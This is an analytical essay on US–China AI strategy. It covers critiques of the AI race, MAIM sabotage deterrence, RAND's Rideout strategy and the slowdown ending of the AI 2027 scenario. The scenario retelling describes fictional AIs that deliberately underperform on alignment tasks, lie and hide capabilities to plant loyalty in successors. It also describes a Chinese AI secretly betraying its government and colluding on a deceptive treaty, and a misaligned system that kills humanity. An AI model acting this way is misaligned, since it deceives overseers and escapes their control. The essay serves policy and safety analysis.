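Arbel and Tokson think the idea of an AI race is mistaken. The space race had a finish line on the Moon, but countries can keep improving their AI indefinitely. They also argue that AI knowledge spreads, so a leader who speeds up often helps its rivals advance too. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors now knew the approach worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that did the same.

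Anthropic agrees that there is no finish line and says calling the competition a race can mislead people. It wants democracies to keep renewing their lead. It also thinks Washington can block the main ways Chinese companies get access to American technology, which are smuggling chips, renting computing power in other countries, and training their models on the answers of American ones (distillation). Anthropic expects that if these were blocked, the American advantage in chips would lead to an advantage in algorithms, because researchers need computing power to test new ideas.

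The o1 example shows the limits of this reply. Washington can restrict chips and punish distillation, but it cannot stop rivals from learning that an approach works once an American company starts selling it. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads have lasted for decades, including those in stealth aircraft and the machines that make the most advanced chips. They attribute this to the technologies' dependence on factories and practical experience that are hard to copy. The dispute is largely about whether the best AI depends more on chips or on ideas, and the answer may change as the technology does.

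Self-improving AI is the hardest case for the critics. Arbel and Tokson doubt that it would create a permanent lead, because technologies usually bring diminishing returns, and a shortage of hardware or electricity could slow the leader down. They accept that exponential growth would weaken their argument. Suppose that AI doubles in capability every month and China is three months behind. The American system is always eight times as capable, even though China reaches every milestone just three months later. If progress slows instead, the same three months matter less and less. Whether a short lead is decisive therefore depends on a growth rate that nobody knows in advance.

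Arbel and Tokson think an American lead in AI is worth having, as it would be in any major industry, and they want the United States to lead in making AI useful, reliable and safe. But they object to treating that lead as important enough to override ordinary regulation, and they consider it reckless to race towards superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it.

Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who has spent 35 years building businesses in China, criticises the strategy on different grounds. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, written for the Asia Society, he argues that the United States is pursuing AGI while China is deploying "good enough" AI throughout its economy. He estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three, even as Washington tightened its export controls. Recent Chinese models also cost about a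 tenth as much to use as comparable American ones.

Anthropic reads the same period differently. It puts the American lead at several months or more and says Chinese companies stayed close by getting around the controls. Graylin's figures can't show which reading is right, because the gap might have closed completely without the controls. Graylin accepts that the controls have limited Chinese chipmakers in the short term and could provide valuable time in a war. His point about putting AI to use is strong, but supporters of American advantage can accept it. Sullivan and Feldman make the spread of American systems the main task in Worlds Seven and Eight, and Anthropic counts adoption at home and sales abroad among the areas where the United States has to compete.

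Graylin also thinks Washington has misunderstood the kind of game it is playing. He compares AI to a stag hunt, a standard example in game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each on their own, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. The stag is superintelligence, and the hares are the everyday benefits of AI. He wants both countries to focus on those everyday benefits for now and pursue superintelligence together once they know how to manage its risks.

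The comparison only works if neither country can get the benefits of superintelligence alone. American officials who want to win the race believe one country can. A RAND model of the AGI race treats acceleration as a trade-off between the perceived benefit of being first and the perceived danger of going fast. If officials expect a large benefit from being first, telling them to trust China won't persuade them to slow down. Graylin would first have to show that the benefit is small or the danger large, and his evidence about shrinking gaps and cheap models only supports the claim that the benefit is small. He does say that the national-security side of the competition is closer to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which leaves room for cooperation.

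### The day after winning

Arbel and Tokson argue that the United States could win such a contest permanently only by conquering China, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation until it submitted. Graylin similarly writes that even if America built superintelligence first, its lead could disappear within weeks or months unless it used the untested system in an all-out attack, which would provoke Chinese retaliation.

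None of the supporters of American advantage proposes such an attack, but they say little about what should happen instead. In World One, Sullivan and Feldman write that if the United States reached superintelligence first, it would have to decide whether to stop other countries from reaching it too. They don't say how it should decide, or what it could do to a nuclear-armed rival. In World Four, they write that it could block others or use the time to strengthen defences and safeguards, but again they don't say which it should choose. World Two gives the fullest picture of a good result, with an American-led order that other countries trust. But Sullivan and Feldman warn that China would probably start racing as soon as the United States succeeded.

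In Anthropic's version of a good 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, most of the world uses them, and the lead deters aggression and gives the United States leverage over China. By Anthropic's own estimate, China would match the abilities of those 2028 models by 2029 or 2030. Democracies are supposed to use the time to set rules for AI, but Anthropic does not say what the rules would be or why China would obey them once it had equally dangerous systems. Anthropic expects the American lead to keep growing, so its good ending depends on the United States staying ahead year after year.

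The Action Plan promises standards and benefits but describes no more definite final state. The players in Two Moonshots had to advise the president just as AGI seemed to arrive, so the exercise ended before anyone faced the consequences.

RAND's *A Networked Leapfrog Strategy to Recapture Technology Leadership* comes closer to a standard officials could check. Its tests of leadership include whether the country's research and industrial base is at least as good as anyone else's, whether it can put new technology to use, and whether any major rival has gained a lasting, dominant advantage in a critical field. A country can pass these tests without dominating anyone, but it has to keep passing them because success is never permanent.

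"Lasting advantage" can therefore mean two different things. The first is a lead that the United States has to keep earning and could lose through bad luck or bad policy. Sullivan's *The Tech High Ground* (2026) fits this meaning, since he writes that the countries that prevail in great-power rivalries are those that adapt. The second is a permanent lead, secured by using a temporary one to make sure that nobody ever catches up. That would protect the United States from a future Chinese lead, but it would also cause the same lock-in that is a risk in "The New '90s".

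The closest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted four years, as Graylin points out. The United States built alliances rather than use the monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union by force, and then had to find a way to live with a nuclear-armed rival.

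## Stability without a winner: the threat of sabotage and RAND's Rideout strategy

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each became able to absorb a surprise nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, a situation strategists call mutual assured destruction. Some writers on AGI want a similar balance between the United States and China, in which neither gains a decisive advantage and neither starts a war to stop the other from gaining one. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose to keep this balance through the threat of sabotage. At RAND, Frelinger and Mueller would rather make the United States hard to cripple, whoever builds AGI first.

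### How the threat of sabotage would work

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A country that tries to build a superintelligence for itself alone endangers its rivals, because it could use the system to dominate them or lose control of it, in which case the system itself would threaten them. The rivals therefore have good reason to disable the project before it finishes, and a government that expects them to do so holds back.

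The attacks could escalate in stages, starting with spying to find out what a rival is building. Blackmailed employees might then tamper with training data, or hackers might quietly spoil a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, a government could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling system or power supply. The next stages would be missile strikes on data centres and then a wider conflict. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think missiles would probably be unnecessary because AI projects are easy to sabotage by other means.

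They deny that they are advocating such attacks. They say they are describing a standoff that may soon exist, much as Cold War analysts described mutual assured destruction without wanting a nuclear war. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, also treats the core of the argument as a forecast about what frightened governments will do. But *Superintelligence Strategy* contains advice too, since it tells governments how to keep the standoff stable:

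- Governments should make clear how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes an attack on a data centre for the start of a general war.
- They should develop better cyberweapons, which would spare them from having to use missiles.
- They should put large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would kill few people.
- They should find ways to tell a dangerous project from ordinary AI use, including inspections. The threat of sabotage would give each side leverage to demand them.

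Deterrence only works on those who have something to lose, so MAIM would do little against terrorists. The strategy therefore includes nonproliferation, which would have governments track advanced chips, guard the files that make up the most capable models, and require safeguards against misuse. The remaining part is competitiveness. Countries would still compete to use AI in their economies and armed forces, but not for sole control of superintelligence. The United States would also make more of its own chips in case it lost access to Taiwan's.

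### A worked example

This table uses illustrative numbers to show what the argument depends on. One country, the leader, chooses whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. Its rival sees the choice, then either waits or sabotages the leader's project. Each box lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Rival waits | Rival sabotages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader holds back | 5, 5 | 1, 3 |
| Leader races | 10, 0 | 1, 3 |

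Sabotage takes resources and invites retaliation, so the rival prefers peace with a restrained leader (a payoff of 5) to attacking it (3). But it would rather attack than live at the mercy of a country with superintelligence (0). The leader can foresee that racing will bring sabotage and leave it with a payoff of 1 instead of the 5 it would get by holding back, so it holds back and nobody attacks.

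If sabotage works only with probability *p*, and a leader whose project survives still gets 10 while the rival gets 0, the leader can expect 10 − 9*p* from racing. That is more than 5 whenever *p* is below about 56%. At 30%, the leader expects 7.3 and races. The rival still attacks, because a 30% chance of getting 3 is better than nothing. An unreliable threat can therefore produce both a race and an attack.

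A reliable threat is dangerous too if the rival can't see what the leader is doing. Suppose the leader is holding back, but the rival thinks there is a probability *q* that the leader is secretly racing. Waiting is then worth 5(1 − *q*) to the rival, and sabotage is worth 3. Once *q* rises above 40%, the rival strikes first, even though the leader has held back. The same can happen if the leader starts moving its data centres underground, because the rival may think this is its last chance to attack. In that case, *q* is the probability that the leader will race once it feels safe.

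If better cyberweapons make sabotage easier and raise its payoff to the rival from 3 to 4, the threat becomes more believable, but the rival now attacks when its suspicion passes 20%. If sabotage would probably lead to nuclear war, the rival would never carry it out and the leader could ignore the threat. Governments need good information about each other to make the threat credible without making mistaken attacks more likely, so MAIM depends heavily on inspections.

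The table also assumes that the rival would leave a restrained leader alone. Root (2026) drops this assumption in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, which models the United States and China. His basic model is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation brings the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage. The possibility of AGI "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes worsens this dilemma. Cooperation becomes possible under some conditions when he adds dangers that the two countries share and that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

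Fear of the technology could restrain the leader even without sabotage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can race or pause, and allows for the harm from a race to outweigh the benefits of winning. In the table, a leader that saw a 60% chance of losing control of its AI and getting nothing would value racing at 4 rather than 10, and would hold back out of self-interest.

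### Is the nuclear comparison a good one?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to show how AGI differs from nuclear weapons. A nuclear power gains from striking first only if the prize is worth more than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*, where *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is the loss from acting in either case. The enemy's ability to hit back keeps the peace by raising the prize needed to justify a strike. If *I* is 10 and *D* is 100, again as an illustration, the prize has to exceed 120 when the strike has an even chance of success and 1,000 when it has a 10% chance.

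In an AGI race, a country that waits doesn't make a catastrophe any less likely, because its rival may cause one anyway. The harm from a catastrophe, *D*, therefore doesn't deter either side, however large it is. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would restore a penalty for going ahead, because the rival would destroy the project.

But this penalty works very differently from nuclear retaliation, because MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to launch a first strike. Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the Cold War balance held because neither side could launch a successful first strike.

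### Red lines, spying and escalation

Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, had already criticised MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), which assessed MAIM's proposals soon after they appeared. One of the paper's main objections is that nobody knows what should trigger an attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than others, so no single advance would be clearly intolerable. Supporters of MAIM can answer that an intelligence explosion would be a usable red line, because handing AI research over to AI is different in kind from building a better chatbot. This is a better line than "AGI", but it is still blurry because companies automate research one task at a time.

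Both governments would also have to know where the line was and believe that the other would act if it were crossed. *Against racing to AGI* warns that there is always someone who "doesn't get the word". President Kennedy made a similar remark during the Cuban missile crisis, when an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace.

Even a clear line helps only if rivals can see a country approaching it. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about AI progress could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He and his colleagues feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia. The usual reply is that the largest projects need enormous data centres and thousands of employees, which gives spies plenty of targets. That makes a project easier to find, but a satellite image of a data centre doesn't show whether the researchers inside have had a breakthrough.

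In September 2025, RAND and Perry World House, a global policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published five papers on the AGI race. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is uncertainty. She thinks states are most likely to miscalculate in the period before AGI, when they can only guess at each other's abilities and intentions, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed is the problem, because competitors already cut corners on safety and the consequences will get worse as AI improves.

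MAIM would hold both countries for years in the period Kreps considers most dangerous, which is a serious flaw if she is right, although those years could be valuable if Brundage is right. The inspections required under MAIM partly answer Kreps's concern, but Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why governments would resist them. Military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would need access to military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" that makes military systems recognisable, for instance through special hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts. Marking military systems could help identify weapons, but it might not reveal a bid for superintelligence that begins in an ordinary commercial laboratory.

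Escalation is perhaps the hardest problem. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, which makes the threat hard to believe. A supporter of MAIM would answer that the attacker only has to ruin the project that matters, and that hackers might do this without a missile strike. But quiet sabotage usually only delays a project. The attacker would have to repeat it, and the victim would learn from each attempt. Mazarr adds that the leader could probably prevent the attack if it finished its superintelligence first.

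James Fearon, a political scientist, questions the fear behind the threat. He argues that AGI won't enable a country to destroy all of a well-prepared enemy's nuclear weapons at once, or to defend itself perfectly against them. Nobody could test such an attack in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them. Even a country with a huge AI-driven advantage in wealth and conventional arms could not safely invade a nuclear power. If that's right, coming second would be unpleasant but survivable, and the 0 in the table is too low.

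But leaders may not believe it. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect from AGI, regardless of what it can actually do. Existing disputes add to the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

These objections show that MAIM is dangerous, but not that it is more dangerous than the alternative. *Against racing to AGI* points out that an open race also raises the risk of escalation. Which is more dangerous depends on whether governments would sabotage each other even without MAIM. If they would, it makes sense to agree on rules in advance, but if they wouldn't, a doctrine of preparing for sabotage could create the danger.

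Finally, a country that fears sabotage will try to protect itself by hiding its computers, spreading them out and building spare ones. This conflicts with the proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang to put large data centres in remote places, where a rival can attack them without killing many people. (Under AI 2040's *Plan A*, both sides would agree to keep their computers vulnerable, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction.) Better chips and algorithms will also make it possible to train dangerous systems in smaller facilities, so *Against racing to AGI* expects any such deterrence to be temporary.

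It adds that countries in a standoff would want AI that strongly favours their own side and can police their rivals. Training AI to behave this way for several years might make it more inclined to seek power, and so harder to align.

### Riding out the transition

In nuclear planning, "riding out" an attack means surviving it with enough left to respond. Frelinger and Mueller apply the idea to AGI. They think an all-out race is dangerous largely because governments expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

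*ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), a blog's assessment of RAND's Rideout strategy, reports RAND's argument that a sprint to AGI relies on a chain of doubtful assumptions. The United States has to get there first, AGI has to bring benefits quickly, the advantage has to last, rivals have to refrain from attacking in the meantime, and American society has to cope with the disruption. Each assumption is plausible alone, but a sprint needs all five. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, all five would hold only about a third of the time.

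Under the Rideout strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to cripple by strengthening and dispersing its facilities, building spare capacity and protecting important staff. It would also learn to respond quickly when an adversary gained a new AI-enabled weapon. The *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* describes two new bodies, a Strategic AI Response Agency to develop countermeasures and a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch for threats. Frelinger and Mueller don't want to slow AI down. Their strategy succeeds if, whatever course AI takes, the United States avoids strategic disaster on the way to AGI and its leaders still have as many options as possible afterwards.

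In the table, this would change the payoffs when the leader races and the rival waits, perhaps from 10, 0 to 6, 4. The rival would then have no reason to attack, because coming second is worth 4 and sabotage only 3. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) makes a similar assumption, giving the country that comes second a positive payoff because it can adopt AGI later. But the leader still prefers racing (6) to holding back (5). Rideout could therefore remove the motive for war while leaving the motive to race, along with the danger of losing control of a hastily built AI.

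Rideout would also weaken MAIM. If the United States made its data centres very hard to disable, China could no longer restrain it by threatening to disable them, and might be tempted to attack while it still could. *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* raises a related worry, that Beijing could see protective measures as preparation for a bid for dominance. An American government that adopted Rideout would therefore need to show that its intentions were defensive.

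In his 2025 paper, Mueller sorted the ways to prevent attacks on AGI projects into making attacks fail, threatening to punish attackers, and giving rivals reasons not to attack. Punishment is difficult when a government can't tell who hacked its data centre or killed its scientist. Rideout relies mainly on making attacks fail. Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, puts more weight on reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would back this up with better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and society-wide protection against AI-enabled attacks and accidents.

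Promises of this kind are easy to make, as Mazarr admits. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models the problem as a game in which the leading state signals that it won't abuse a decisive advantage. Its rival, which can't see the leader's true intentions, then decides whether to start a preventive conflict. The signal can also change what the leader gains by exploiting its advantage later. This matters because an aggressive government would readily make a promise it could break without penalty, so a restrained government needs a commitment that an aggressive one would lose too much by copying.

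The biggest objection to both RAND proposals is that AI, unlike a missile, may be able to improve itself. *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* argues that if it can, a country that survived the transition might only have postponed its defeat. The 4 in the revised table would then drop back towards 0, and the motive for sabotage would return. Mazarr replies that discoveries need testing and factories take time to build, which would slow even a brilliant AI's effect on the balance of power. That is reasonable to expect for the first few years, but much less certain after an intelligence explosion.

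*ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* also finds an inconsistency. Frelinger and Mueller criticise MAIM for assuming that governments can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet their own strategy needs an intelligence centre that can spot dangerous AI applications in time. These tasks differ, since a new weapon needs factories, tests and trained soldiers, and so should be easier to detect than progress inside a laboratory. But an AI-enabled cyberweapon may leave few such traces. The blog also argues that the strategy may not be as cheap as Frelinger and Mueller suggest, because spare and dispersed facilities cost money and could slow American research.

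### An ending or a postponement?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't want their standoff to last for decades. They hope countries will grow rich from AI that falls short of superintelligence, depend more on each other's prosperity, and gradually become less hostile. The countries would then develop superintelligence together, slowly and with little tolerance for risk, under the supervision of several governments and with an agreement to share the benefits. This ending is much more attractive than the standoff, and it could satisfy the demand for aligned superintelligence under legitimate oversight.

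This final stage is hard to reach because it needs at least as much cooperation as the voluntary moratorium that they dismiss. They expect wealth and time to make that cooperation possible. The United States and the Soviet Union set a partial precedent when they signed their first treaties limiting nuclear arms in 1972, after years of mutual deterrence. But those two countries could maintain their standoff for as long as they liked. Under MAIM, each improvement in chips or algorithms makes the threat of sabotage less effective, so governments would have to reach an agreement before deterrence failed, without knowing when that would be.

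MAIM therefore postpones the race to superintelligence, and its value depends on how governments use the time. They could be far better placed to build superintelligence safely if they spend that time on alignment research and learn to inspect each other's projects. But if they spend it preparing to attack each other's data centres, they may face the same race a few years later with less trust.

Rideout has no final stage. Frelinger and Mueller want to preserve options, so they leave open who will control AGI and what they will do with it. Their definition of AGI is also too loose to show when the transition is over, according to *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT*, so officials would never know they had succeeded. This is less of a fault than it sounds, because a defence policy can succeed for decades without an end point. Alignment is a larger gap, because protected data centres and quick countermeasures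 might limit the harm from a rogue AI but don't make American AI any more likely to do what its designers intended.

Under both strategies, power stays with the governments that already have it, and either side can abandon the arrangement at any time. That makes a standoff easier to reverse, and easier to break, than permanent American dominance. A few leaders and intelligence officials would decide in secret whether to sabotage a rival, and the countries that would suffer from the resulting war would have no say.

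RAND has since combined the search for stability with the older goal of American advantage. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) describes a newer RAND strategy, "Freedom of Action", which also tries to keep options open while much about AI is uncertain. It would fund safety research, better monitoring of computing power, and technology to verify future agreements. Its stated purpose is to secure an American geopolitical advantage and to ensure that humanity survives with its agency intact. A government that keeps its options open this way could still bid for dominance later, so its rivals would have reason to keep preparing for that.

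## The slowdown ending of AI 2027

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a committee votes to delay more capable AI for safety. The delay is short and binds only American companies. Only months after the vote, the American government seeks dominance and achieves it. By 2030 the United States controls a world government.

The AI Futures Project centers its plot on two fictional developers. OpenBrain is the leading American AI company, and DeepCent leads a project in which the Chinese government has pooled the country's best researchers and most of its compute. Both endings start in October 2027, after a whistleblower leaks an internal memo to the *New York Times* warning that Agent-4, OpenBrain's most capable AI, may be working against the company. The evidence is alarming but inconclusive. Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to it, as though it had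 been doing them badly on purpose. Tools that scan its internal activity also keep detecting thoughts about deception and AI takeover.

The White House already fears that OpenBrain is growing too powerful. It expands its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The committee must decide whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4.

### Three months of delay

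The committee votes 6 to 4 to slow down, partly because the public is angry and partly because its members are afraid. OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 coordinate, so they have to message each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which multiplies its alignment expertise by five. They take saved versions of Agent-4 from earlier weeks, isolate them and ask each one the same questions about its research. Because the isolated copies can't agree on a story, their lies contradict each other. The researchers discover that Agent-4 has largely worked out how to read the inner workings of an AI, and has hidden this so that it can make the next model loyal to itself. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

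Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, reasons in written English that people can follow. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it can't plot for long without the researchers noticing. It speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. By January 2028 the researchers have used it to develop Safer-2, which is aligned, still reasons in readable English, and is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. By that measure, the slowdown sets OpenBrain back three months.

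Those months are enough for DeepCent to catch up, since China has not slowed down. The President tries to protect OpenBrain's position by getting it more compute. He negotiates with the heads of the other American AI companies, then uses the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, to shut down the AGI projects of OpenBrain's five closest American competitors. They sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, compared with about 10% for China's project.

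This works because the other companies cooperate. Their leaders accept token payments and bring no lawsuits in return for places in the merged project. A president who met resistance might find the merger much harder. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that a literal reading of the Act appears to allow such measures, but that their feasibility is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

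The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains why compute determines the rest of the plot. The group estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the advanced chips suitable for AI, China 15% and everyone else 10%. China makes up some of the difference by concentrating its chips in one project while American companies compete with each other, but it loses that advantage once those companies merge. China can't compensate with a larger number of talented researchers either, because they need compute to test their ideas. In the group's model, a thousandfold increase in research talent, all of it as good as the best human researchers, speeds up progress only 25-fold.

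American supremacy in this ending depends on AI progressing very quickly, as well as on the merger. If Washington keeps enforcing its chip controls as poorly as it did in 2025, the group thinks China could make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s. The group concedes that China would be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion came that late.

### The agreement that both governments turn down

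In December 2027, OpenBrain and DeepCent have AIs of similar ability, but OpenBrain's extra compute will soon put it ahead. The Chinese government wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one. Diplomats discuss a pause in AI development, a merger of the two projects into one international laboratory, and an inspection agency like the one that monitors nuclear programmes, but the governments adopt none of these. Instead, the United States tightens export controls and requires all chips to carry tamper-resistant devices that report their location.

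Inspection doesn't fail for technical reasons. An appendix to the scenario describes several ways to check compliance. The most reliable is for both countries to switch off their AI chips and let inspectors confirm it, but this would be extremely expensive. A cheaper option is to seal each chip in a box with a device that reports what the chip is doing. Each country would help design the other's devices and supervise their installation. Either side might still hide a few data centres, but a hidden site with 5% of a country's former compute could do research only about 5% as fast. It would fall far behind the large monitored sites, which would still be running.

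The AIs in the story are fairly confident that a scheme for verified restraint would work. The two governments refuse because neither wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither trusts its engineers' assurances that the other side couldn't cheat. AI 2027 therefore portrays verified restraint as difficult but achievable.

By February 2028 OpenBrain has Safer-3, which is better than human experts at nearly every intellectual task. When researchers ask it for the most dangerous thing it could do, it describes how to build and release an organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. The President asks it for strategic advice, and it gives him three options. The United States could keep its AI locked up and let China overtake it. It could race until it was strong enough to defeat China, by force or by undermining it from within. Or it could make a deal that gives each side most of what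 it wants, lowers the risk of war and leaves more time for caution. The President consults the committee and chooses to race, which the scenario calls "We win, they lose". He thinks China may not go to war, and that if it does, he can probably make a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons.

At this point Safer-3 speeds up American research 200-fold, and DeepCent's model speeds up Chinese research 150-fold. If both countries would otherwise have progressed at the same rate, each month adds 50 months of ordinary progress to the American lead. China slows down only because of American cyberattacks and its precautions against them, which cut its speed by about 25% in December and 40% by February.

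In April, OpenBrain builds a superintelligence, Safer-4. OpenBrain's alignment researchers can no longer keep up, and AIs have written most of the argument that Safer-4 is safe. Some of the researchers beg for more time but don't get it, because DeepCent is close behind and the United States has to win. The same argument had failed to persuade the committee in October, when the majority accepted that slowing down might cost OpenBrain its lead. The slowdown has given OpenBrain a safer design but hasn't reduced the pressure to race. It has delayed superintelligence by only about four months, judging by the AI Futures Project's summary, which places superintelligence at the end of 2027 if nobody slows down.

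### Two treaties in July 2028

In June, American diplomats warn their Chinese counterparts that DeepCent-2, China's new superintelligence, is probably misaligned. They offer to prove it if China lets them examine the model. China suspects a trick and refuses, but agrees to run tests designed by Safer-4. DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that it may have sabotaged the tests, since it manages security at China's data centres, but the Chinese don't listen.

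The Americans are right about DeepCent-2. In July, it secretly contacts Safer-4 and admits, in easily deniable terms, that it cares nothing for China. It wants to accumulate power and computing resources and spend eternity on research puzzles, and it regards the Chinese population as an obstacle. It offers to betray its government and asks what Safer-4 will give it in return.

The two AIs settle the terms quickly. Safer-4 and the United States are stronger, so they get the rights to most of the resources in space, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 cares little about what happens on Earth, so in exchange for a few percent more of those resources, it will let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government and install one loyal to the United States.

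Neither AI trusts the other, so they need a way to enforce the bargain. They agree to design a third AI together, Consensus-1, whose highest priority is to carry out the treaty. The two countries will replace their AI chips with new ones that can run only this system, and monitors will check that both do so at the same pace. They don't have to replace every chip, because once most of the powerful computers on both sides are running Consensus-1, a country that wanted to attack the other would first have to defeat its own machines.

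A government can't openly replace its chips without a public explanation, so the AIs also write a decoy treaty. It appears to be an ordinary peace agreement that gives both countries nearly everything they want, and it calls for the same chip replacement. People can watch their governments enforce the decoy without realising that this also enforces the secret bargain.

| | What it knows | What it gets |
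| --- | --- | --- |
| The White House | Both treaties | Rights to most of space and a free hand over China |
| The American public | The decoy | An end to the arms race |
| The Chinese government | The decoy | Peace for about two years, then its own overthrow |
| DeepCent-2 | Both treaties | A permanent share of the resources in space |

Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, which goes ahead. People in both countries celebrate the treaty.

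Around 2030, large pro-democracy protests break out in China. The Communist Party tries to suppress them, but its AI systems sabotage the effort, and the protests turn into a bloodless, drone-assisted coup, followed by elections. The American and Chinese superintelligences have been planning this for years. Similar events happen elsewhere, and countries join a federal world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously under American control.

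In the slowdown ending, people no longer live in poverty even in poor countries, many diseases are curable, and the Chinese get to vote. The AI Futures Project expects that most people would do far better than they had hoped in 2025. The ending also counts as a complete American victory. The United States uses a false treaty to get China to disarm, removes China's government, and then leads a world government that other countries have no practical way to refuse.

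### The deal in the race ending

The race ending also includes a treaty that both countries celebrate. The committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4, which builds a successor loyal to itself, Agent-5. In November 2027, China offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders see no reason to stop while they are winning, and the President agrees. Two years later, after a frightening arms race, the two countries' superintelligences suggest that both sides replace them with a single system designed to help America and China flourish. This system, also called Consensus-1, is in reality a compromise between two misaligned AIs to share the world rather than fight over it. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

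In both endings the AIs negotiate the agreement that matters, and the public learns its true terms too late or not at all. In the slowdown ending, however, Safer-4 tells its own government the truth. Alignment protects the people who control the AI but does little for everyone else the bargain affects. A footnote in the race ending makes a similar comparison, using C. S. Lewis's term "Conditioners" from *The Abolition of Man* for people who gain the power to shape all later generations as they please. The Conditioners are Agent-4 and its Chinese counterparts in the race ending and, according to the footnote, the Oversight Committee in the slowdown ending.

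### Rule by an unelected committee

After the merger, the Oversight Committee consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. It approves every change to the Spec, the document that sets out the goals and rules an AI should follow. Its orders take priority over those of any individual, so the committee can use all of Safer-4's capabilities.

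Some members of the Oversight Committee daydream about taking over the world, and an appendix explains how one of them might do it. If the Spec tells the AIs to obey the company's chief executive, he could order them to build the next generation with a secret loyalty to him, which might not even be illegal. Once those systems were running the army and the civil service, he would no longer need his official position. A president with a loyal AI workforce would have similar opportunities.

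The committee adopts several safeguards against this. All members must approve changes to the Spec, the Spec prohibits AIs from helping with unauthorised attempts to alter future AIs, and every member can read the records of everyone else's conversations with the models. Requiring AIs to reason in readable English also makes hidden loyalties easier to detect. These measures are sensible, but they mainly protect the members from each other, and they would not protect anyone else if the members agreed among themselves. The appendix mentions other safeguards that might protect outsiders, such as training AIs to follow the law, testing whether military AIs would refuse to assist a coup, and giving many people access to the same capabilities.

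Voters have very little control over the committee. During the 2028 campaign, the committee debates whether to let the candidates use Safer-3 and gives both major parties equal access, partly out of principle and partly because somebody might tell the press if it didn't. So the election is fair because the committee allows it to be. When voters ask the Vice President who controls the AIs, he vaguely mentions a group of national security experts and technocrats. When his opponent calls for Congress to take charge, the Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow.

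The Vice President wins the election easily, but this is weak evidence that Americans have approved their government's actions. His popularity comes largely from a peace treaty whose real terms voters don't know. A few months earlier, OpenBrain had also released to the public a superhuman AI with secret instructions to make people feel better about AI. The scenario includes no vote in Congress on either the public version of the treaty or the real one. People in other countries have even less influence. Europeans call for their own AI effort but can't build one good enough, and people in Africa, South America and the Middle East watch themselves become irrelevant.

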